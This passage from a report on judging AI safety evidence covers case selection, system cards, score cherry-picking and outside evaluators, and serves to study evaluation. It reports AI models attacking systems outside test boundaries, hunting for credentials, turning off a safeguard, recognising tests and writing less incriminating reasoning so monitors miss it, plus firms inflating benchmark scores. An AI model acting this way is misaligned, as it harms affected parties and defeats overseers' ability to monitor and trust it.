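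The sample doesn't support some of their conclusions. In the 12 cases with complete data on the subject, they found that security was "never a pure project killer". But the sample included only live projects, so it couldn't contain one that security requirements had stopped. They would have found the same thing whether such requirements stop no AI projects or half of them, so the finding has a likelihood ratio of 1. The appendix even lists legal or compliance teams blocking a project as a cause of earlier failure in 18% of cases.

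The foreword has a similar problem. Comparing companies with very different results, the researchers write that "the difference was never the AI model" and always the organisation. But a company whose model was too unreliable to use would have had no live deployment to describe, so the study would have left it out. The researchers' own figures also cast doubt on "never". Broken or immature technology was a cause of earlier failure in 16% of cases, and the choice of model was critical in 19%. Organisation may well matter most, but to show that, the researchers would have needed to include companies that gave up.

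A third finding could cause real harm if a clinic manager took it as a reason to cut back nurse review. The median productivity gain was 71% where the AI handled at least 80% of the work and people reviewed only exceptions, compared with 30% where people approved every output. Pereira and colleagues warn that the gap partly reflects the tasks, because companies tend to give AI more freedom where mistakes are recoverable. Their breakdown by function supports the warning. Field service, which typically required approval, averaged an 80% gain, while claims processing, which typically didn't, averaged 50%. Denrell's point about risky practices also applies, because companies where light review ended in disaster are probably missing from the sample.

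The study includes no rates of harm, and the evidence for some of the benefits is weaker than it looks. In a construction company's procurement project, the 30% productivity gain and tenfold return are projections over several years. Several accounts come from a supplier or an investor instead of the company using the system. A logistics company's invoice software was 85% accurate, and the company's president was content with 80%. With over 100,000 invoices a year, 85% accuracy could mean over 15,000 wrong ones, and the researchers don't report what the mistakes cost.

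Many of the cases are still useful for showing that something can be done. Only 6% of the deployments began with data that was fully ready for AI, so a company doesn't always have to clean up its data first. One bank, whose policy had forbidden outside software, built a system that replaces customers' names and dollar amounts with fake ones before sending a request to a cloud model, then restores the real ones in the reply. Another bank could copy that design even if many other attempts had failed.

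### How to make a set of cases stronger

A company that wants its cases to support a claim about all its deployments should first list every deployment, including those that have ended. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, show that even data on "all countries" can mislead, because they omit countries that did not survive, and the factor under study may have affected which ones survived. A complete list of current customers has the same flaw. The company and its critics may disagree about whether a clinic that tried the assistant for a month belongs on the list, and they should settle that before anyone sees the results.

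The company should then write down and date the rule for choosing cases, also before seeing the results. The safest rules are to include every deployment or to draw at random. Suppose that 5% of the 1,000 clinics have a serious problem. The chance that a random draw misses all of them is about

0.95^30 ≈ 21% for thirty clinics, and 0.95^60 ≈ 5% for sixty.

If reviewers visit 60 of the 1,000 clinics and find no serious problems, that is fairly good evidence that fewer than one in twenty clinics has one, but 30 visits would not be enough. Rarer problems take many more visits to find. If only ten clinics were affected, reviewers would have to visit about 260 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

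This arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise a problem whenever they visit a clinic that has it. If they notice it only half the time, visiting sixty clinics is hardly better than visiting thirty and noticing it every time, and the review has about a 22% chance of missing the problem entirely. Reviewers would miss it more often if they read the marketing department's summary of each clinic instead of visiting.

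Who makes the draw also matters. If 5% of clinics were affected, a company that privately drew thirty clinics, and redrew whenever it disliked the results, would have a 91% chance of getting a set with no affected clinics within ten tries. It could then truthfully describe that set as random. An outsider should therefore make the draw, once, and publish the result whatever it is.

Small random samples can also be unrepresentative by chance, so Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, warn against drawing very few cases without first dividing the population into groups. If eighty of the clinics use the Spanish version of the assistant, a random draw of thirty has about an 8% chance of including none of them. Drawing twenty English-language clinics and ten Spanish ones removes that risk, but whoever calculates the overall rate then has to weight each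 group by its size. Still, *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* compares nine methods by simulation and finds that simple random sampling was among the three that generally did best.

Whoever publishes the results should account for every clinic drawn. If four of the thirty refuse a visit, the result is at best twenty-six clean and four unknown, and the four may have refused for a reason that bears on the result. The publisher should also describe withdrawals and failures in as much detail as successes, because readers can probably learn more from a clinic that cancelled after a death than from one that saved some money.

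Each case also needs a baseline, such as the nurse telephone line's record at the same clinic, and a note of anything else that changed that year. Even then, a before-and-after comparison is weaker than a controlled study.

A company can use both random and critical cases. It can check a random sample of clinics to estimate how many have a problem, then send an investigator to the worst one to find out why.

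### Questions to put to a published case

Most published cases meet few of these conditions. A reader can find out which by asking the company the following questions.

| Question | Defect it can detect |
|---|---|
| How many deployments have there been, including those that ended? | An unknown total, from which the company could always find a good case |
| Who chose this case, by what rule, and did they know the result? | Selection by outcome |
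| Which customers withdrew or refused to take part, and why? | Missing failures |
| Why does the account start and end when it does? | A period chosen, or ended by luck, at a good moment |
| What happened before, and what else changed? | Credit given to the AI system for something else |
| Which harms did anyone look for, and how long did they follow people up? | Harm that nobody would have noticed |
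| Who supplied the figures, and are they measurements or forecasts? | An interested source, or a hope presented as a result |
| Which version was in use, with which safeguards and staff? | A result from a different system or an easier setting |
| Does the conclusion say "this happened here" or "this usually happens"? | An existence proof presented as a rate |

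## Companies' own tests and safety reports

A company can test its AI system before release, including in situations too dangerous to try on real patients, and publish the scores. Developers of the largest models do this in a system card, a document published with a model or product that reports its tests, limits and safeguards. Most of this evidence is first-party. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations from 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal.

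### From a test to a claim

Suppose the triage company announces that its assistant "caught 97% of emergencies in clinical testing". That claim depends on several decisions. The company tested for missed emergencies but not for other hazards, such as bad advice about medicines. Doctors wrote 100 emergency cases in clear English and included every relevant symptom. The company tested the June version of the assistant with nurse review switched on, and counted an emergency as caught if the assistant recommended urgent care or flagged the conversation for a nurse. The assistant recommended urgent care in 88 of the cases. The company set the pass mark at 95% after seeing some early results, and someone in marketing shortened "97 of 100 written cases" to "97% of emergencies".

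The man who died of a heart attack after a nurse read his flag fifty minutes late would have counted as a success in this test.

Even if the 97% score is accurate, it doesn't establish the company's safety claim, which allows at most ten cases of serious harm in the year's million conversations. If 20,000 of those conversations involve a possible emergency, an assistant that misses 3% of them misses 600. The claim would then hold only if no more than one in sixty of those misses led to serious harm. A perfect score wouldn't establish the claim either, because 100 out of 100 is still compatible with a miss rate of nearly 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1 emergency in 2,000, the company would need about 6,000 test cases without a miss.

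### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI released the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, alongside what was then its most capable public model. The health chapter is the part most relevant to the clinics. Its main tests are HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which score a model's answers to health questions from the public and from clinicians.

| Decision | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
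|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The chapter covers health answers, mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm | How often the model misses an emergency, which has no score of its own |
| Test set | Both HealthBench tests are public | The simulated mental health conversations |
| Model version | The model's name and the date of a correction | The reasoning setting, and what the correction put right |
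| Safeguards | Whether they were on in several other chapters | Whether they were on for HealthBench |
| Scoring | Raw scores, answer lengths and the formula that adjusts for length | Who or what graded the answers |
| Threshold | Nothing | The score at which OpenAI would have held the model back |
| Wording | Comparisons with earlier models | Whether the score is good enough for medical use |

Readers can recompute the length adjustment. Long answers tend to score higher on HealthBench Professional, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its raw score of 68.2 drops by 3.5 points to the 64.7 in the card.

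Astra's HealthBench score is harder to assess. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the results because of a "misconfiguration" that it didn't describe. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a score of 63.4. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60.5, so the improvement is 2.9 points in the launch post and 4.2 in the system card. The card has no confidence intervals for these scores, so readers can't tell how much of either improvement is noise. Corrections like this are common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had the wrong model name in several figures, which the company fixed two days after publication. Both companies provide a dated list of changes, which is much better than editing without notice.

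Test results also depend on the unit of scoring. For its mental health tests, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. A clinic would care about the share of conversations with no violations, which can be lower. If 99% of messages comply and violations are independent, only about 82% of conversations with twenty model messages are free of violations.

OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that its earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. They therefore can't be converted into a rate of harm. Choosing cases this way also favours the newer model in any comparison. Suppose two versions of the triage assistant each get a random 5% of cases wrong, independently of each other. On a test made up of the old version's mistakes, the old version scores 0% and the new one about 95%, though neither is safer.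 OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its section on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), where it says it expected its older models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

OpenAI described Astra more boldly in the launch post than in the card. In one test, OpenAI set models very hard hacking exercises and planted a "honeypot", a server outside the permitted target from which a model could steal the answer. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. In the card, OpenAI cautions that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary". In the launch post, OpenAI reports the result in the introduction without that caution and describes Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

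Companies also describe risk in words, which requires judgment that scores can't replace. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It is reassuring that Anthropic changed its assessment in response to bad news. But two readers could agree with "low" while having very different probabilities in mind.

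### With and without safeguards

The triage company got 88 without nurse review and 97 with it, and published only the better result. A clinic needs both, because the result without nurse review is a better guide to what happens at night, when there may be nobody reading the flags.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should publish tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build weapons, both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them by jailbreaking the model, retraining it or stealing it. Tests with safeguards measure what an ordinary user can get from the model, but they give only a minimum for the possible harm, because no tester can try every attack.

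Knowing both results can lead to a different decision than knowing only one. A model with dangerous abilities that reliably refuses to use them may be suitable for a monitored online service, but letting people download it would be reckless. A model with no dangerous abilities that refuses nothing may be safe today, though the company should fix its refusals before building a more capable one. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice in early 2025 and found that Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with safeguards, while Anthropic had reported results only for a version of Claude that rarely refused. OpenAI had published both kinds of results for its o1 model.

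The Astra card illustrates why both matter. OpenAI gave its models office tasks with traps, such as ambiguous instructions that could lead to an unauthorised payment. It ran the tasks with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval.

| Tasks with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the approval policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the approval policy (the default for users) | 8.0% | 3.0% |

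With the policy that users actually have, the difference between the models is less than threefold, but a company could cite only the first row and claim that the new model is more than five times safer.

The reasoning setting raises a similar problem, because it changes how much effort a model spends on an answer. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest setting, since most use is at low settings, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices seem right. In the Astra launch post, a single note for all the tables, including the one on alignment, describes the scores as "the maximum at any effort".

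### What studies of disclosure have found

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and elsewhere. The items to report include the number of questions, a sample question, the model version, the active safeguards, the uncertainty, a human score for comparison, and the result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a company could meet all of them with a poor test, but readers could then see that the test was poor.

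In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they tallied. But the best result for any single test was 5 of 19 applicable criteria in the Gemini report, 11 of 20 in the o3 report and 11 of 23 in the Claude report. None of the three included a sample question or specified what would have falsified its conclusions.

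Omissions like these can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggests that o3 posed no added danger. OpenAI used an easier format, with one correct answer per question. When the test's creators ran their recommended format, in which a model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. They published that format after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have used it. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three.

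In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined reporting on wider effects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They compared 186 reports that developers published with their models against 248 sources published later, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They graded the detail on each topic from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reporting averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

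The difference in diligence is probably smaller than that gap suggests. The researchers found the outside papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, so a paper on bias was bound to report something about bias, while a developer got a zero for every topic it skipped. They also graded how detailed the reporting was, not whether the evaluations were sound. The decline over time is harder to attribute to the study's method. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest, and developers' reporting of environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had shown that they could measure these things before they stopped publishing the results. One developer told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

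Missing details also make it hard to check one source against another. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, test and measure. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and test. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

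### Picking the best of several results

A company that runs a test several times, or tests several versions of a system, can choose to publish only the highest score. Its claim about the system will then be too favourable, even if every number it publishes is correct.

Suppose *k* versions are equally good, with a true score μ, and chance moves each measured score by a typical amount σ (the standard deviation). If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected best score is

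μ + σ·m(k),

where m(k) is about 0.6 for two results, 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten and 2.5 for a hundred.

Suppose the triage assistant has a true catch rate of 90% for emergencies, and the company tests it on ten fresh sets of 100 cases. Each score has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the best of the ten will average about 94%. If the pass mark is 95%, the assistant has a 6% chance of passing on one set but a 45% chance of passing on at least one of ten. A reader who doesn't know that there were ten tests can't correct for this, just as a reader of a customer showcase can't correct for selection without knowing how many customers it was drawn from.

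The best-known measured case is about general ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on which of two models answered better. It found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would have overstated their quality by about 2 standard deviations, though some were presumably better than others. McCaslin and colleagues cite this work as a warning that the same could happen with safety tests. Meta denied inflating its scores by publishing results from an internal version, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

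Forlini mainly discusses the Astra launch post. Archived copies show that Astra's reported hallucination rate (how often it makes false statements in an internal test) changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours and later back to 4.2%. The mathematics test score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version and set-up, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that companies can re-run tests very quickly to get better numbers, and that the system card omits the number of items in the hallucination test.

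These changes don't prove that OpenAI was picking favourable results, since it reversed some of them and others raised rivals' scores. But a safety figure that can halve in an afternoon is too unstable to rely on unless it is published with the number of test items and runs. The problem isn't limited to companies. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

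The choice of test set-up can change a model's score much more than noise does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a reasoning test when run with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's software. The launch post shows Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard software.

A company can avoid the problem with little extra work. It can fix the number of runs and the set-up in advance and publish every result, or it can choose the best version and test it once more on new cases. The second score is free of the bias if the company publishes it regardless of the result.

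### Why a pass may not predict conduct in use

A test covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Astra never attacked the honeypot in OpenAI's own test. For the same system card, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a related test, a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by offering malicious code to a simulated open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The honeypot result alone would have given readers little reason to expect any such attacks.

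A score also goes out of date when a supplier updates the underlying model. The supplier may publish a new card, as OpenAI did for its August update, but that card won't include the triage company's 100 cases, so the company has to run them again.

Models can also recognise tests. Apollo Research, a safety lab that examined Astra before its release, found that the model mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. In this report's terms, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, because a badly behaved model that knew it was being watched might have produced the same results. The problem appeared again in the UK institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), where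 newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested.

One response is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write the next turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests. The gap between the models remained when OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such awareness. This is better evidence than a honeypot with no failures. However, the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI also reports in the card that Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, so Astra's lower count may partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

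The triage company could use the same method. In transcripts of old calls to the nurse line, patients ramble, leave out symptoms and change their minds, and the company could find out what happened to them afterwards.

### Reports on responsible conduct

System cards also contain claims about how a company behaved. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI writes in the Astra card that it then tightened its controls by encrypting the model's files, monitoring all work in which Astra-based models used tools, alerting staff who could stop that work, and pausing projects that didn't comply. These statements are specific enough for an insider to contradict, and a false one could have legal consequences. But the section on these controls doesn't cover how often the monitor raised an alarm, how quickly anyone responded, or how many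 projects OpenAI paused.

Research on ordinary practice gives some reason to ask for such details. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. They found that awareness had grown, responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine, and companies had adopted more toolkits, guidelines and policies. But practitioners often lacked the training and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools often didn't fit their products. A company could therefore report truthfully that it has principles, a checklist and a responsible-AI team, even if its engineers lack the time and training to use the checklist.

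The review has limits. Two thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments, so most of the evidence is what practitioners say about their work. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. The review's findings suggest which documents to ask a company for, but they don't show whether that company is careful.

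Suppose every careful company publishes a set of principles and 90% of careless ones do too. Published principles then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 as evidence that a company is careful. A dated record showing that the triage company delayed a profitable release because of a failed test would be stronger evidence. If half of careful companies could produce such a record and only 5% of careless ones could, its likelihood ratio would be 10.

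### What only the company knows

First-party evidence is still useful. Reuel and colleagues point out in their study of social impacts that only developers can say authoritatively where their training data came from, what the model cost and how they treated the workers who moderated content. Often only the company can test a model without its safeguards, because outsiders usually get the public version.

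Companies also have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test useless. To address the first problem, STREAM allows a company to give the sensitive details to an independent body and include that body's statement in its report. For the second, Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question, which shows a good deal about the test while giving very little of it away.

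A company's unfavourable statements about its own model deserve extra weight. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor, that it was flagged more often than its predecessor for searching for passwords and other credentials, and that it turned off a safeguard to complete a task. A company has little reason to publish such statements unless they are true, so they are much stronger evidence than a good score from the same company.

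Only the triage company knows whether 97 was its first result or the best of ten. Its test log would show which it was, and would also include the 88.

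## Testing by outside evaluators

A clinic that doubts the triage company's figures can ask an outside evaluator, such as a university, government institute or non-profit, to run the test. These evaluators have no product to sell, but they usually work on terms the company has agreed to, and those terms affect how much a good result proves.

### Epic's sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every fifteen minutes. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient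 without it, so guessing would get 0.5.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019. They used diagnosis codes and clinical signs to identify the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. Using only the model's scores from before the sepsis began, they found an AUC of 0.63.

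At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but caught only 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. Patients with sepsis were roughly twice as likely to trigger an alert as those without it (a likelihood ratio of 2). Most of the patients with sepsis whom the model flagged were already getting antibiotics on time. It flagged only 183 whose treatment was late, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

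Epic's figure may have been correct. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis onset, the AUC rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. The model's inputs included doctors' actions, such as ordering antibiotics, so a late score partly reflected what the doctor already suspected. A model that accurately identifies patients with sepsis may therefore still be poor at warning doctors in time.

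Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients before relying on it. Results from one hospital may also not hold at others. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model again at Michigan, on 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.62 using scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47, no better than chance, using only scores from before doctors began treating it.

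A mediocre sepsis predictor may still help patients if a pharmacist acts on its alerts. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a more favourable result for the model, from a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients in Cleveland. When doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts, patients waited a median of 2.3 hours for antibiotics, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital.

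Epic overhauled the model in 2022. *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (Ross, 2022) reports that the new version uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and relies less on antibiotic orders, and that Epic recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. All the figures above concern the original version, so a hospital can't use them to judge whether the new one works well or poorly.

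### How the terms of a test change a clean result

The Michigan researchers chose their own question, already had the data and could publish what they liked. Evaluators of AI systems often have less freedom. Suppose a university tests the triage assistant and reports no serious fault. Let *d* be the chance that its researchers would have found a serious fault if there was one, and *s* the chance that readers would have heard about it. If an assistant without a fault always gets a clean report, the likelihood ratio of that report, as evidence that there is no fault, is

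LR = 1 / (1 − d·s).

Suppose outside researchers would find nine faults in ten, publish every fault they find, and never report a false one. The absence of a published fault is then 10 times as likely if the system has no fault as if it has one. If the company suppresses half of what they find, it is only 1.8 times as likely.

Whoever chooses what to test can make *d* zero. For example, a test of the English-language assistant can't find a fault in the Spanish one. With the most advanced models, the developer usually has the first say in that choice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes risk assessment as the work of companies' internal teams, which outsiders may support "where appropriate". Experts consulted for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) said that companies give outside evaluators access to proprietary models voluntarily. The effect is visible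 in the work of METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports on its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Twelve were partnerships with the developer. The three done without company involvement all cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

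The tester's access matters just as much. A tester who can only send messages from invented patients through the assistant's public chat window can't discover that a nurse took fifty minutes to see a flag, because that delay appears only in the clinics' logs. The tester would give the same clean report with or without the delay, so for that fault the report has a ratio of 1. Testers of a language model face similar limits if they can't switch off its safeguards or read its reasoning. OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read reasoning traces since GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

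In October 2026, Anthropic went further and announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. *Anthropic Allows Independent Researchers to Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that they have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. An evaluator working inside the company can notice problems that the test plan doesn't cover. Companies have reason to be careful with this access, because an evaluator can leak secrets or be hacked. METR's *Updates* page records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though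 METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The effect of testing time is easier to quantify. If the university has an even chance of finding a given fault in each week of testing, a clean report has a ratio of 2 after one week and 8 after three. The real chance will vary from week to week, because testers find the easy faults first. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found new vulnerabilities when they spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system that autumn. An evaluator who stopped after three days might have reported a clean result. Evaluators often can't keep testing because the company has a release date. Several of the experts described this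 tension to Staufer and colleagues.

Payment can reduce both *d* and *s*. If the triage company pays the university and will decide next year whether to hire it again, the researchers have a reason to stop looking early and to word bad news gently. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, the mapping of 75 system cards, found that developers fund some of the outsiders who help evaluate their models, and that the money for outside evaluation comes from a small set of recurring donors, companies and governments.

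METR takes no payment for its evaluations. It says it is funded mainly by donations, refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which means free use of models that other customers pay for.

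Anthropic has a different arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses deploy AI. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture has more to lose from a damning report than METR does, because it has so much money at stake in the partnership.

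Under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, Syzov reports. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Under broader terms than before, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still give its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important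 evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In the earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can follow most of the reasoning in that report, but they have to take much of the November assessment on METR's word. METR adds that much of the evidence missing from the November assessment had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion on it would be useful.

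Even so, a redaction does far less damage when readers know about it. If the university may print "the company removed a finding about flags at night", clinics know to ask about those flags. But if the company can delete the finding without a trace, *s* for that finding is zero, and readers can't distinguish the report from one about a safe assistant.

### What companies do with the findings

Even a thorough and honest test may not lead to any changes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest attempt to measure how often companies act on outside evaluators' findings. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

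Most of those findings didn't call for a response. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what could be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. They then searched for a response that was specific and in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%).

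Governments did little more. Casper and colleagues found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

A company may have fixed a problem without announcing it. It may not want to describe a new safeguard to the people who will try to break it, or its engineers may have found the same fault first and seen no reason to credit anyone else. If companies had fixed about 90 of the 179 problems but publicly credited the outside finding for only 25, the count would be the same as if they had fixed 25 and credited every one. So the 14% with a documented response is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies respond. "Proportionate" is also a judgment, and a company might reasonably dispute some of the 154.

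The researchers' conclusion allows for this. They found limited public evidence that companies respond consistently, in a way that others can attribute and verify. Public evidence is what matters for a claim of responsible conduct, because a buyer can't give a company credit for fixes that nobody can see. Evaluators can also easily check for an undocumented fix by repeating their tests. If the university had found that the assistant misses heart attacks in patients who call them indigestion, it could run the same cases on the next version without the company's help.

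Some companies make their responses to evaluators public. METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, in October 2025, along with what OpenAI did about them, according to METR's *Updates* page. Casper and colleagues want more formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those used in overseeing food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

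### Whether the test could have found the fault

Generous terms don't help if the test is poor. OpenAI's playbook, published in May 2026, is guidance for the people who test its models, and much of it covers how scores can mislead. It begins by separating three kinds of claim that an evaluation may support, which concern the most a model can do, how models compare under equal conditions, and how well safeguards withstand an attack. OpenAI argues that each needs a different set-up, in particular a different "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software that let a model carry out a task.

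To estimate what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest credible harness and a generous budget. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A report should therefore present the score as what the model achieved with that budget, not as its limit. To compare models, the evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for each. To test safeguards, the evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack from the kind of adversary the claim is about.

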